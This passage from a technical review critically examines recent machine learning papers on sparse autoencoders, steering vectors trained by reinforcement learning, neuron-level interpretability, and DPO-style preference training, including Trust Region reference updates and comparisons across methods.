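The current version of the paper emphasizes interpretability more than speed. SAEs commonly suffer from absorption, in which a feature for words starting with L, for example, may not activate on "Lion" because a separate lion feature activates instead. KronSAE tended to reduce absorption in Gemma-2 2B at sparsities from 8 to 64. Kurochkin and colleagues suggest that the pairing rule helps, since a feature can be active only when both its parts are.

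The parts are often vague. One base value responded to the suffix "-like", compass directions and spiritual ideas. Paired with an extension for regions and directions, it gave a feature for geographical directions, and paired with one for spiritual concepts, it gave a feature for consciousness and metaphysics. These pairings look like a logical AND, but pairing the same base with an extension for specific names and abbreviations gave a feature for steroids and hormones, which one would not expect from either description. The researchers leave open whether the descriptions are incomplete or the strength of the activations carries extra meaning.

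The researchers also made artificial data in which features come in correlated blocks, and measured how well each SAE recovered the blocks on a scale from 0 to 1. TopK scored 0.12 and the KronSAE variants scored between 0.17 and 0.30. KronSAE assumes such blocks, so this test checks that the design works as intended, and the researchers treat it that way. The largest real model they tested has about two billion parameters.

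### Adding features for a specialist domain

An SAE trained on English web pages is unlikely to learn features for Russian or organic chemistry, even if the language model has them. Retraining it on specialist text can erase what it has already learned. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAE Boost, which freezes the old SAE and trains a second, much smaller one on specialist text to reconstruct the old one's error. If the old SAE reconstructs the language model's activation x as x̂, this error is x − x̂. At inference, SAE Boost adds the two SAEs' outputs. The second decoder has no constant term, so it contributes nothing when none of its features is active.

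The second SAE had 1,024 features, with about five active per token. The researchers tested it with their own SAE for Qwen2.5-7B and with a public one for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

| Variance explained in the domain | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% → 71.6% | 55.1% → 70.2% |
| Russian text | 45.5% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 71.3% |
| United Nations debates | 69.3% → 77.4% | 66.8% → 75.6% |

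The language model also predicted text better when it ran on the reconstructed vectors. On Russian text, Qwen's prediction error (cross-entropy) fell from 4.72 to 2.06. On general text, explained variance and prediction error changed by less than 1 percent. Using all three additions at once lowered explained variance by about one point or less in each domain.

SAE Boost does better than simpler methods on some measures but not others. Full retraining reached 85.0 percent on the United Nations debates, but its score on general text fell from 71.9 to 51.5 percent. Adding 1,024 new features to the old dictionary and training only those gave results much closer to SAE Boost's. This method matched SAE Boost on the debates and did slightly better on chemistry (72.6 percent) and Russian (74.1 percent), but it used more active features (71 per token on Russian, against 62 for SAE Boost). SAE Boost's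 main advantage over this method is therefore sparsity, along with slightly better results on general text.

When trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, the second SAE could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31 percent, and the harm disappeared only after about 200 million tokens. Koriagin and colleagues also report that the new chemistry features were easier to predict from their descriptions than ordinary features, with an average score of 0.75 against 0.67. But they scored the new features on chemistry texts and the ordinary ones on general web pages, which may explain some of the difference.

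In a concurrent paper on ensembles of SAEs, Soham Gadgil, Chris Lin and Su-In Lee also train SAEs in sequence on the remaining error. They aim for better reconstruction and more varied features in general, whereas SAE Boost is meant to improve reconstruction in one domain without affecting others.

### Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning

The steering described so far used directions from an SAE or averages over example texts. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained the vectors directly. They add one vector to the residual stream after each layer, the same for every token, and freeze all of the model's own weights. The vectors start at zero. For each mathematics problem x the model writes several answers y, and an answer earns a reward r of 1 if it gives the correct result in the required format and 0 if not.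 Training then moves the vectors in the direction

(r − r̄) ∇ log π(y | x),

averaged over the answers, where r̄ is the mean reward for that problem and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer. If three of four answers are right, each right one counts with weight 0.25 and the wrong one with −0.75, so the right ones become more likely.

Sinii and colleagues put the number of parameters that steering vectors add to an eight-billion-parameter model at about 0.0016 percent of the total. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and training 4,096 numbers for each layer gives 131,072 trained values.

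The first version of the paper used two sets of problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). After training on GSM8K, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.6 to 73.8 percent on that set with steering vectors, and to 78.9 percent with full fine-tuning. The 0.6 percent probably reflects the missing answer format more than an inability to do arithmetic. When trained and tested on MATH, the model scored higher with steering vectors (51.4 percent) than with full fine-tuning (44.5 percent). The researchers credit the small number of trained values, which may prevent overfitting, but they tried few training settings, so full fine-tuning may have been badly tuned.

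In a second paper, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used six harder benchmarks and two larger models.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random sampling | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Untrained, most likely token each time | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| Steering vectors in all layers | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8% | 26.4% |

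Measured from the first row, the vectors recover 97 percent of full fine-tuning's gain in Qwen and 96 percent in Llama. Measured from the second row, where the untrained models pick the most likely token at every step, they recover 95 and 88 percent respectively. Picking the most likely token gives the untrained Llama model two thirds of full fine-tuning's gain over the first row. Much of what reinforcement learning did for Llama, with either method, may therefore have been to make its choices less random.

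### What the trained vectors do

Sinii and colleagues also trained one vector at a time to study the effect of each layer. Qwen reached about 40 percent with a vector at one of the best layers, not far below its score with the full set.

The last layer's vector raised Qwen's accuracy to 29.4 percent, achieving about half of the gain from full fine-tuning. No later layer processes this vector, so it can only make some tokens more likely and others less likely. It mainly made answers more likely to begin with "To", as in "To solve this problem". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the favoured word was "Step" and the effect was weaker.

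The vector one layer earlier works mainly through the final layer's MLP. In Qwen, the researchers could add it after attention without loss, as long as they trained it there. It too made "To" more likely, but it also raised the probability of newlines and the symbols that open comments in Python code. It made words such as "calculations" more likely relative to "solution", which may have kept the model from finishing too early.

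Vectors from earlier layers are harder to explain. By the time an early vector's effect reaches a later layer, it is nearly at right angles to the vector trained there, so the network does not simply turn one into the other. The first paper tried to interpret the vectors of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by finding the words closest to them. These were programming terms and proper names for layer 2, words about correctness for layer 17, and connectives such as "because" and "therefore" for layer 30. This method ignores what the later layers do, so the result for layer 2 in particular is only weak evidence of what that vector means.

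Steering vectors trained on one model often improve related models. The vectors from Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94 percent of the gain that version got from its own vectors. But some transfers failed, and the vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the instruction-tuned 7B model worse.

Sinii and colleagues take the results as evidence that reinforcement learning brings out reasoning skills the model already has. They assume that a steering vector can only strengthen existing features, which is plausible, but the accuracy scores can't establish it. The "To" experiment is better evidence, since adding one word can hardly teach a model mathematics. However, the added word accounts for only part of the gain, and the experiment used small models from 2024, so it doesn't show whether longer training of larger models adds new skills.

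### Reading neurons directly

The case for SAEs rests largely on superposition, which would also explain why individual neurons often seem to mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an old image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames the model's architecture and weak tools. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in language models have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately.

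A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Anthropic reached a similar view in November 2026. According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), Part 1 found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once, that neurons write in roughly the same set of directions in every layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons in a way that people can interpret. In Shone and Dunlap's own tests, neurons chosen without training steered models about as well as trained methods. These neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but better than keyword or similarity search.

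inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the Goodfire figures come from one model, in which keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons per token raised the prediction loss by 2.9 percent. Across 23 open models allowed the same increase in loss, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest. An SAE with 32 or 128 active features gives a person a much shorter list to read but loses some of the information.

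Even if Cammarata and Anthropic are right, the trained steering vectors are unaffected, because they don't depend on SAEs. The neuron work may even help explain them. A neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so it acts like a steering vector that is active only in certain contexts. The vector in Qwen's second-to-last layer works mainly through the next MLP, and one could check which neurons it activates there.

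The measurements for HierarchicalTopK, KronSAE and SAE Boost would still be correct, but they would matter less. A model's neurons need no extra training, so an encoder that needs less compute would be less useful. A second dictionary for Russian would be unnecessary, because the neurons that process Russian are already in the model. SAE Match would also be much less useful, because it undoes an arbitrary numbering that only separately trained SAEs have. The comparison of directions used to build flow graphs could also work for neurons, if neurons write in similar directions across layers.

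SAEs would still have some uses even then. Neurons are part of the MLPs, while an SAE on the residual stream also captures what attention and earlier layers have written there. And if a fact is spread over many neurons, researchers would still have to find which ones belong together, which is close to what SAEs were meant to do.

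## Training on preferences without a reward model

The group trained its steering vectors on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. No program can check whether a reply is helpful or a summary reads well, so developers collect preference pairs instead. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which is better.

The older method of training on preference pairs has three steps. First, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to respond in roughly the right manner. Next, a separate reward model learns to predict which response people prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the model, now called the policy, to produce responses with higher reward, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model.

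Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the first step and replaces the other two with ordinary training on the pairs. If π is the best policy for a reward r under that penalty, then

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + c(x),

where x is the prompt, y a response, π_ref the reference policy and c(x) a number that depends only on the prompt. The ratio of probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward. Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels c(x) and gives the loss

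−log σ(m), where m = β [log π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)].

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The scaled margin m starts at 0 because the policy and the reference begin as the same model. β sets the strength of the comparison with the reference. At β = 0.1, m reaches 4 when the difference in brackets is 40. At β = 0.01, the difference must reach 400, so the policy can move much further from the reference before the loss levels off.

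### A reference policy that moves

DPO can widen the gap between two responses while making both less likely. Suppose the policy initially gives each a probability of 1 percent. If training lowers the preferred response to 0.5 percent and the rejected one to 0.05 percent, the loss at β = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.10. But the other 1.45 percentage points have moved to responses that nobody rated, some of which may be bad. This is one explanation of overoptimization, the loss of quality as the policy moves far from its starting point. Researchers usually measure this distance with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ.

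In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski and colleagues use their moving reference policy to reduce overoptimization, an approach they call Trust Region, or TR. The soft update averages the weights of the two models after every training step:

π_ref ← απ + (1 − α)π_ref.

With α = 0.6, the SFT model makes up 40 percent of the reference after one step and 1 percent after five, so the reference follows the policy closely. The hard update replaces the reference with a copy of the policy every τ steps. Each version adds 3 to 7 percent to training time.

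Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this should help because it restores the curvature of the loss. With p = σ(m), the curvature with respect to m is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when m is 0 and about 0.018 when m reaches 4. They suspect that if the probabilities of both responses have started to fall by then, such a flat loss makes the fall hard to reverse. Copying the policy into the reference sets m back to 0 and the curvature back to 0.25. It also restores the training signal on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, and removes the pull towards the SFT model. The formula doesn't guarantee that further training will raise the probability of the preferred response instead of lowering the probabilities of both again.

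They first tried this on a toy problem with nine possible action sequences. A tiny recurrent network learned three of the sequences in its SFT stage and then trained on a single preference pair. Across 100 runs, DPO moved some probability onto the seven sequences outside the pair. TR-DPO made those seven less likely and the preferred sequence more likely.

The researchers also built TR versions of two methods related to DPO, called IPO and KTO. IPO uses a squared loss that pushes the gap between the two responses toward a fixed value, while KTO scores each response separately, with weights for gains and losses. Results on the toy problem also supported TR-IPO, but ordinary KTO showed no overoptimization there, so TR-KTO had nothing to correct.

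### Tests on language models

The first real tests used Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on two tasks, dialogue and summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each TR model with its ordinary counterpart on 500 prompts. Across the 18 combinations of three methods, three sizes and two tasks, models trained with the hard update won more often than they lost in 15, and those trained with the soft update did so in 10. Most of the leads were smaller than about eight points, so with 500 prompts they could be due to chance.

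The largest gains came from the hard update on summarisation, with τ at 512 steps. By the paper's listed settings (one pass over the data and 128 examples per step), those runs lasted about 573 steps. The reference would have changed only once, near the end, when the learning rate had fallen to about an eighth of its peak. One wouldn't expect a change that late to have such a large effect.

A better test of overoptimization varied β on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 rated answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. The ordinary and TR versions scored similarly when they stayed close to the SFT model. As KL divergence from that model grew, the ordinary versions got worse sooner, and the TR versions had better ratings at the same divergence.

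The main results come from Llama 3 8B Base on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a GPT-4 judge picks a model's answers over fixed baseline answers. The length-controlled version adjusts for the judge's bias towards long answers.

| Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary | Soft update | Hard update |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |

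KTO gained little at these settings but reached 20.7 percent with other values of α and τ. It was also erratic on Pythia dialogue, where TR-KTO roughly tied with KTO at α = 0.6 but lost 75 percent of comparisons at α = 0.7.

Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that relying on GPT-4 as the judge is a limitation. A bigger problem is that they took the figures for ordinary DPO, IPO and KTO from another team's paper, whose set-up they copied. They tried many values of α and τ for their own methods on AlpacaEval 2 itself, and the reported α = 0.8 and τ = 32 were the best for DPO and IPO.

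The TR methods didn't make the models safer against deliberate attacks. One automated jailbreak method succeeded against every model tested, with or without a moving reference.

### The "15 percent" claim

T-Bank announced in April 2025 that the method improves the quality of answers by up to 15 percent on five measures. The same release lists gains of 2.3 to 15.1 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, which match the table above using the better update for each method. The largest gain, for IPO, is 15.1 points, but in relative terms TR-IPO's win rate is about double that of ordinary IPO. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3, the best gains were between 3.2 and 8.2 points.

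T-Bank also reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on summarisation. The paper gives 8.4, 14.3 and 15 percent for TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO. These figures are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the 6.9-billion-parameter model with the hard update. At 12 billion parameters, TR-DPO lost slightly more often than it won. The claim has a basis in the paper, but it seems to combine the largest figure, 15 percent, from one test with five measures from another, which appear to be the GPT-4 ratings of coherence, helpfulness and so on.

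### Eight methods under one protocol

Many variants of DPO have appeared since 2023, and their inventors usually report that theirs is better. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained eight of them with the same SFT stage and preference data, tuning the learning rate and β for each. They sorted the methods by how each scores a response and how each uses the scores of the two responses in a preference pair.

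| Score | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|
| Policy relative to reference | DPO, IPO, SimPO | APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO |
| Odds, π/(1 − π) | ORPO | ASFT |

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, while a pointwise loss pushes the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down independently. SimPO has no reference policy, but one can treat it as having a reference that gives every response the same probability.

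ORPO and ASFT originally combined SFT and preference training in one stage. On Llama 3.1 8B, running SFT first and then training on only the preference part of the loss raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate from 14.8 to 24.1 percent, compared with 23.4 percent for DPO. Removing the SFT term from the later loss was essential, because ORPO scored only 13.4 percent when it was kept after a separate SFT stage. Using just 5 to 10 percent of about 208,000 conversations for the SFT stage was enough for the methods to reach at least 95 percent of their full-data performance.

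In the main comparison at 8 billion parameters, the four pairwise methods scored between 26.8 and 28.3 percent and the four pointwise methods between 20.8 and 23.2 percent. At 3 billion, the pairwise methods scored 10.6 to 11.4 percent and the pointwise methods 10.3 to 10.6 percent, and the two groups differed on some other benchmarks but not on all of them. On summarisation with the 3-billion model, nearly every method won more than 90 percent of comparisons, and a pointwise method, APO-Zero, came first.

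The paper reports p = 0.014 for the 8-billion-parameter results. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, and the real division gave the largest difference, so p is 1/70, the lowest value the test can give however wide the gap. The test also doesn't show whether a new training run would give the same scores.

The researchers tested the methods on mathematics problems, which can be graded without a GPT-4 judge. On Qwen2.5-7B, the results of the pairwise methods overlapped with those of the other group, but on the 14-billion-parameter version all four pairwise methods were more accurate, at 31.5 to 32.8 percent against 30.8 to 31.0 percent. The researchers also put two other scores from recent work into both kinds of loss. The pairwise version did better each time, which is good evidence for the pairwise form because nothing else in the loss changed.

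They conclude that the choice between pairwise and pointwise matters most and the type of score is secondary. That holds for the two types in the table, but not for forward-KL, one of the added scores. On the 14-billion-parameter model, its pairwise form reached only 28.4 percent, below all four of the original pointwise methods. Switching from DPO's score to forward-KL lowered the result by 4.4 points, and then switching from pairwise to pointwise lowered it by another 0.9.

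### Why pairwise losses might do better

The proposed explanation starts from the average score of all the responses to a prompt, which can vary between prompts. With β = 1 and scores of 2 for the preferred response and 1 for the rejected one, the pairwise loss is −log σ(2 − 1) = 0.31. If both scores rise by 3, their difference and the pairwise loss stay the same, but ASFT's pointwise loss rises from −log σ(2) − log σ(−1) = 1.44 to 4.02. Pointwise training therefore pushes the average score to change even though the ranking is already right.

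Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this takes up capacity the model could use to correct pairs it still ranks wrongly. If the task is very hard for the model, neither kind of loss works well, and if it is easy, the model has enough capacity for both jobs. A performance gap between the two kinds of loss should therefore appear only at intermediate difficulty, which is where Gorbatovski and colleagues place the 8-billion-parameter model.

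They tested this on artificial data with networks of one to eight hidden units. All the losses did equally well when the average score was the same for every prompt. When it differed between prompts, the pairwise losses did better at three hidden units, but the difference disappeared in networks with more than four. In the trained 8-billion-parameter models, scores also varied more from prompt to prompt after pairwise training, while results for the 3-billion-parameter models were mixed.

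The results fit this explanation, but it is easy to label a case "in between" after seeing them. For the mathematics tests, the explanation requires that the task was too hard for the 7-billion-parameter model but not for the 14-billion-parameter one. A stronger test would be to predict in advance the model size at which the gap closes again. The analysis also assumes a fixed, offline set of pairs, and the researchers don't extend it to training where the policy keeps producing new responses for comparison. They leave open whether removing differences in average score is useful in itself.

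### Would a tuned DPO match TR-DPO?

According to the comparison, a new method can look better because nobody tuned the old one. The comparison doesn't include the TR methods, but its figures cast doubt on the group's own earlier result. Tuned DPO reached 26.8 percent on Llama 3.1 8B, after training on the same two datasets that the TR experiments used with Llama 3 8B. This is close to TR-DPO's 27.3 and 27.7 and far above the borrowed 18.2. Tuned IPO reached 28.2, much closer to the best TR-IPO result of 29.5 than to ordinary IPO's 14.4.

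The newer base model scored 10.3 after SFT and the older one 8.5, but this 1.8-point difference is small next to DPO's improvement of 8.6. Tuning may have provided much of the benefit of a moving reference. The best β for DPO was 0.003, so m reaches 4 only when the difference in log-ratios passes 1,300, and the loss stays curved for much longer. The TR-DPO paper had already recognised this effect of a low β but argued from the Pythia ratings that it wasn't enough. Those ratings cover only one small model, so settling the question would require comparing a tuned DPO with a tuned TR-DPO on the same larger model.

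An outside test gives TR-DPO limited support. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces ε-DPO, which adjusts the KL penalty separately for each preference pair. On the same dialogue data as the Pythia tests, both TR-DPO variants moved further from the starting model than DPO did, but they couldn't match ε-DPO at equal KL divergence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which shows how to run TR-DPO in the TRL library, describes letting the model move further as the method's purpose, because with a fixed reference the growing penalty eventually stops improvement.

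### What other comparisons found

In most independent tests, the differences between methods are small or depend on the circumstances. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 DPO variants on school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five runs each. ORPO scored highest, with 53.9 percent against 49.8 for DPO, but this lead wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Cal-DPO, a pointwise method, scored 52.2, which is consistent with pairwise methods having no clear advantage in small models.

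Two methods with similar average scores can differ widely on individual benchmarks. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), DPO beat SimPO by an average of one point over 11 benchmarks when both trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same data. DPO led by 7.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, but SimPO was ahead on several other benchmarks, including both coding tests. The T-Bank group's 8-billion-parameter comparison relies on AlpacaEval 2 and similar chat benchmarks, so its ranking of methods may not carry over to other uses.

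Results also depend on how the preference pairs are chosen. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that one selection method worked with DPO but much less well with IPO and SimPO. Randomly chosen pairs worked better with IPO and SimPO than with DPO, but only in large datasets.

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) compares the methods' formulas rather than their results. It reduces several variants to DPO, and it reduces SimPO and ORPO to a single form. The second reduction must leave out some detail, because SimPO scores a response by its log-probability and ORPO by its log-odds. Still, this paper too suggests that some methods with different names are effectively the same.

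### Training from rewards without gradients

The group's *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) uses evolutionary search instead of gradients for the reinforcement learning step that DPO avoids. After SFT with LoRA, ESSA splits each of the added weight matrices into fixed directions and a few strengths (its singular values) and searches only over the strengths, about 2,000 to 4,000 numbers. It generates many random variants, scores their answers with a reward and shifts the search towards the better ones. On school mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, ESSA reached 86.7 percent, compared with 82.3 for GRPO (a standard reinforcement learning method) on LoRA weights and 87.0 for GRPO on all weights. On instruction following with Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 55.5 percent, compared with 48.3 for LoRA-GRPO and 69.2 for full GRPO. With 128 graphics processors, it reached a set accuracy on competition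 mathematics 7.8 times faster than LoRA-GRPO, though the researchers didn't tune GRPO's batch size for that many processors. ESSA can also need far more scored answers than GRPO (1.76 million against 123,000 on instruction following), so a reward model that takes a lot of compute could cancel the speed advantage.

F-GRPO, the team's 2026 method for keeping rare correct answers, also trains on rewards. Plyusov and colleagues tested the mechanism in a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct answers rose for every group size, but with medium-sized groups it became concentrated on a small share of them. Giving less weight to easy problems reduced this concentration. On a 2025 mathematics competition, F-GRPO trained with eight answers per problem solved about as many problems within 256 attempts as ordinary GRPO trained with 32.
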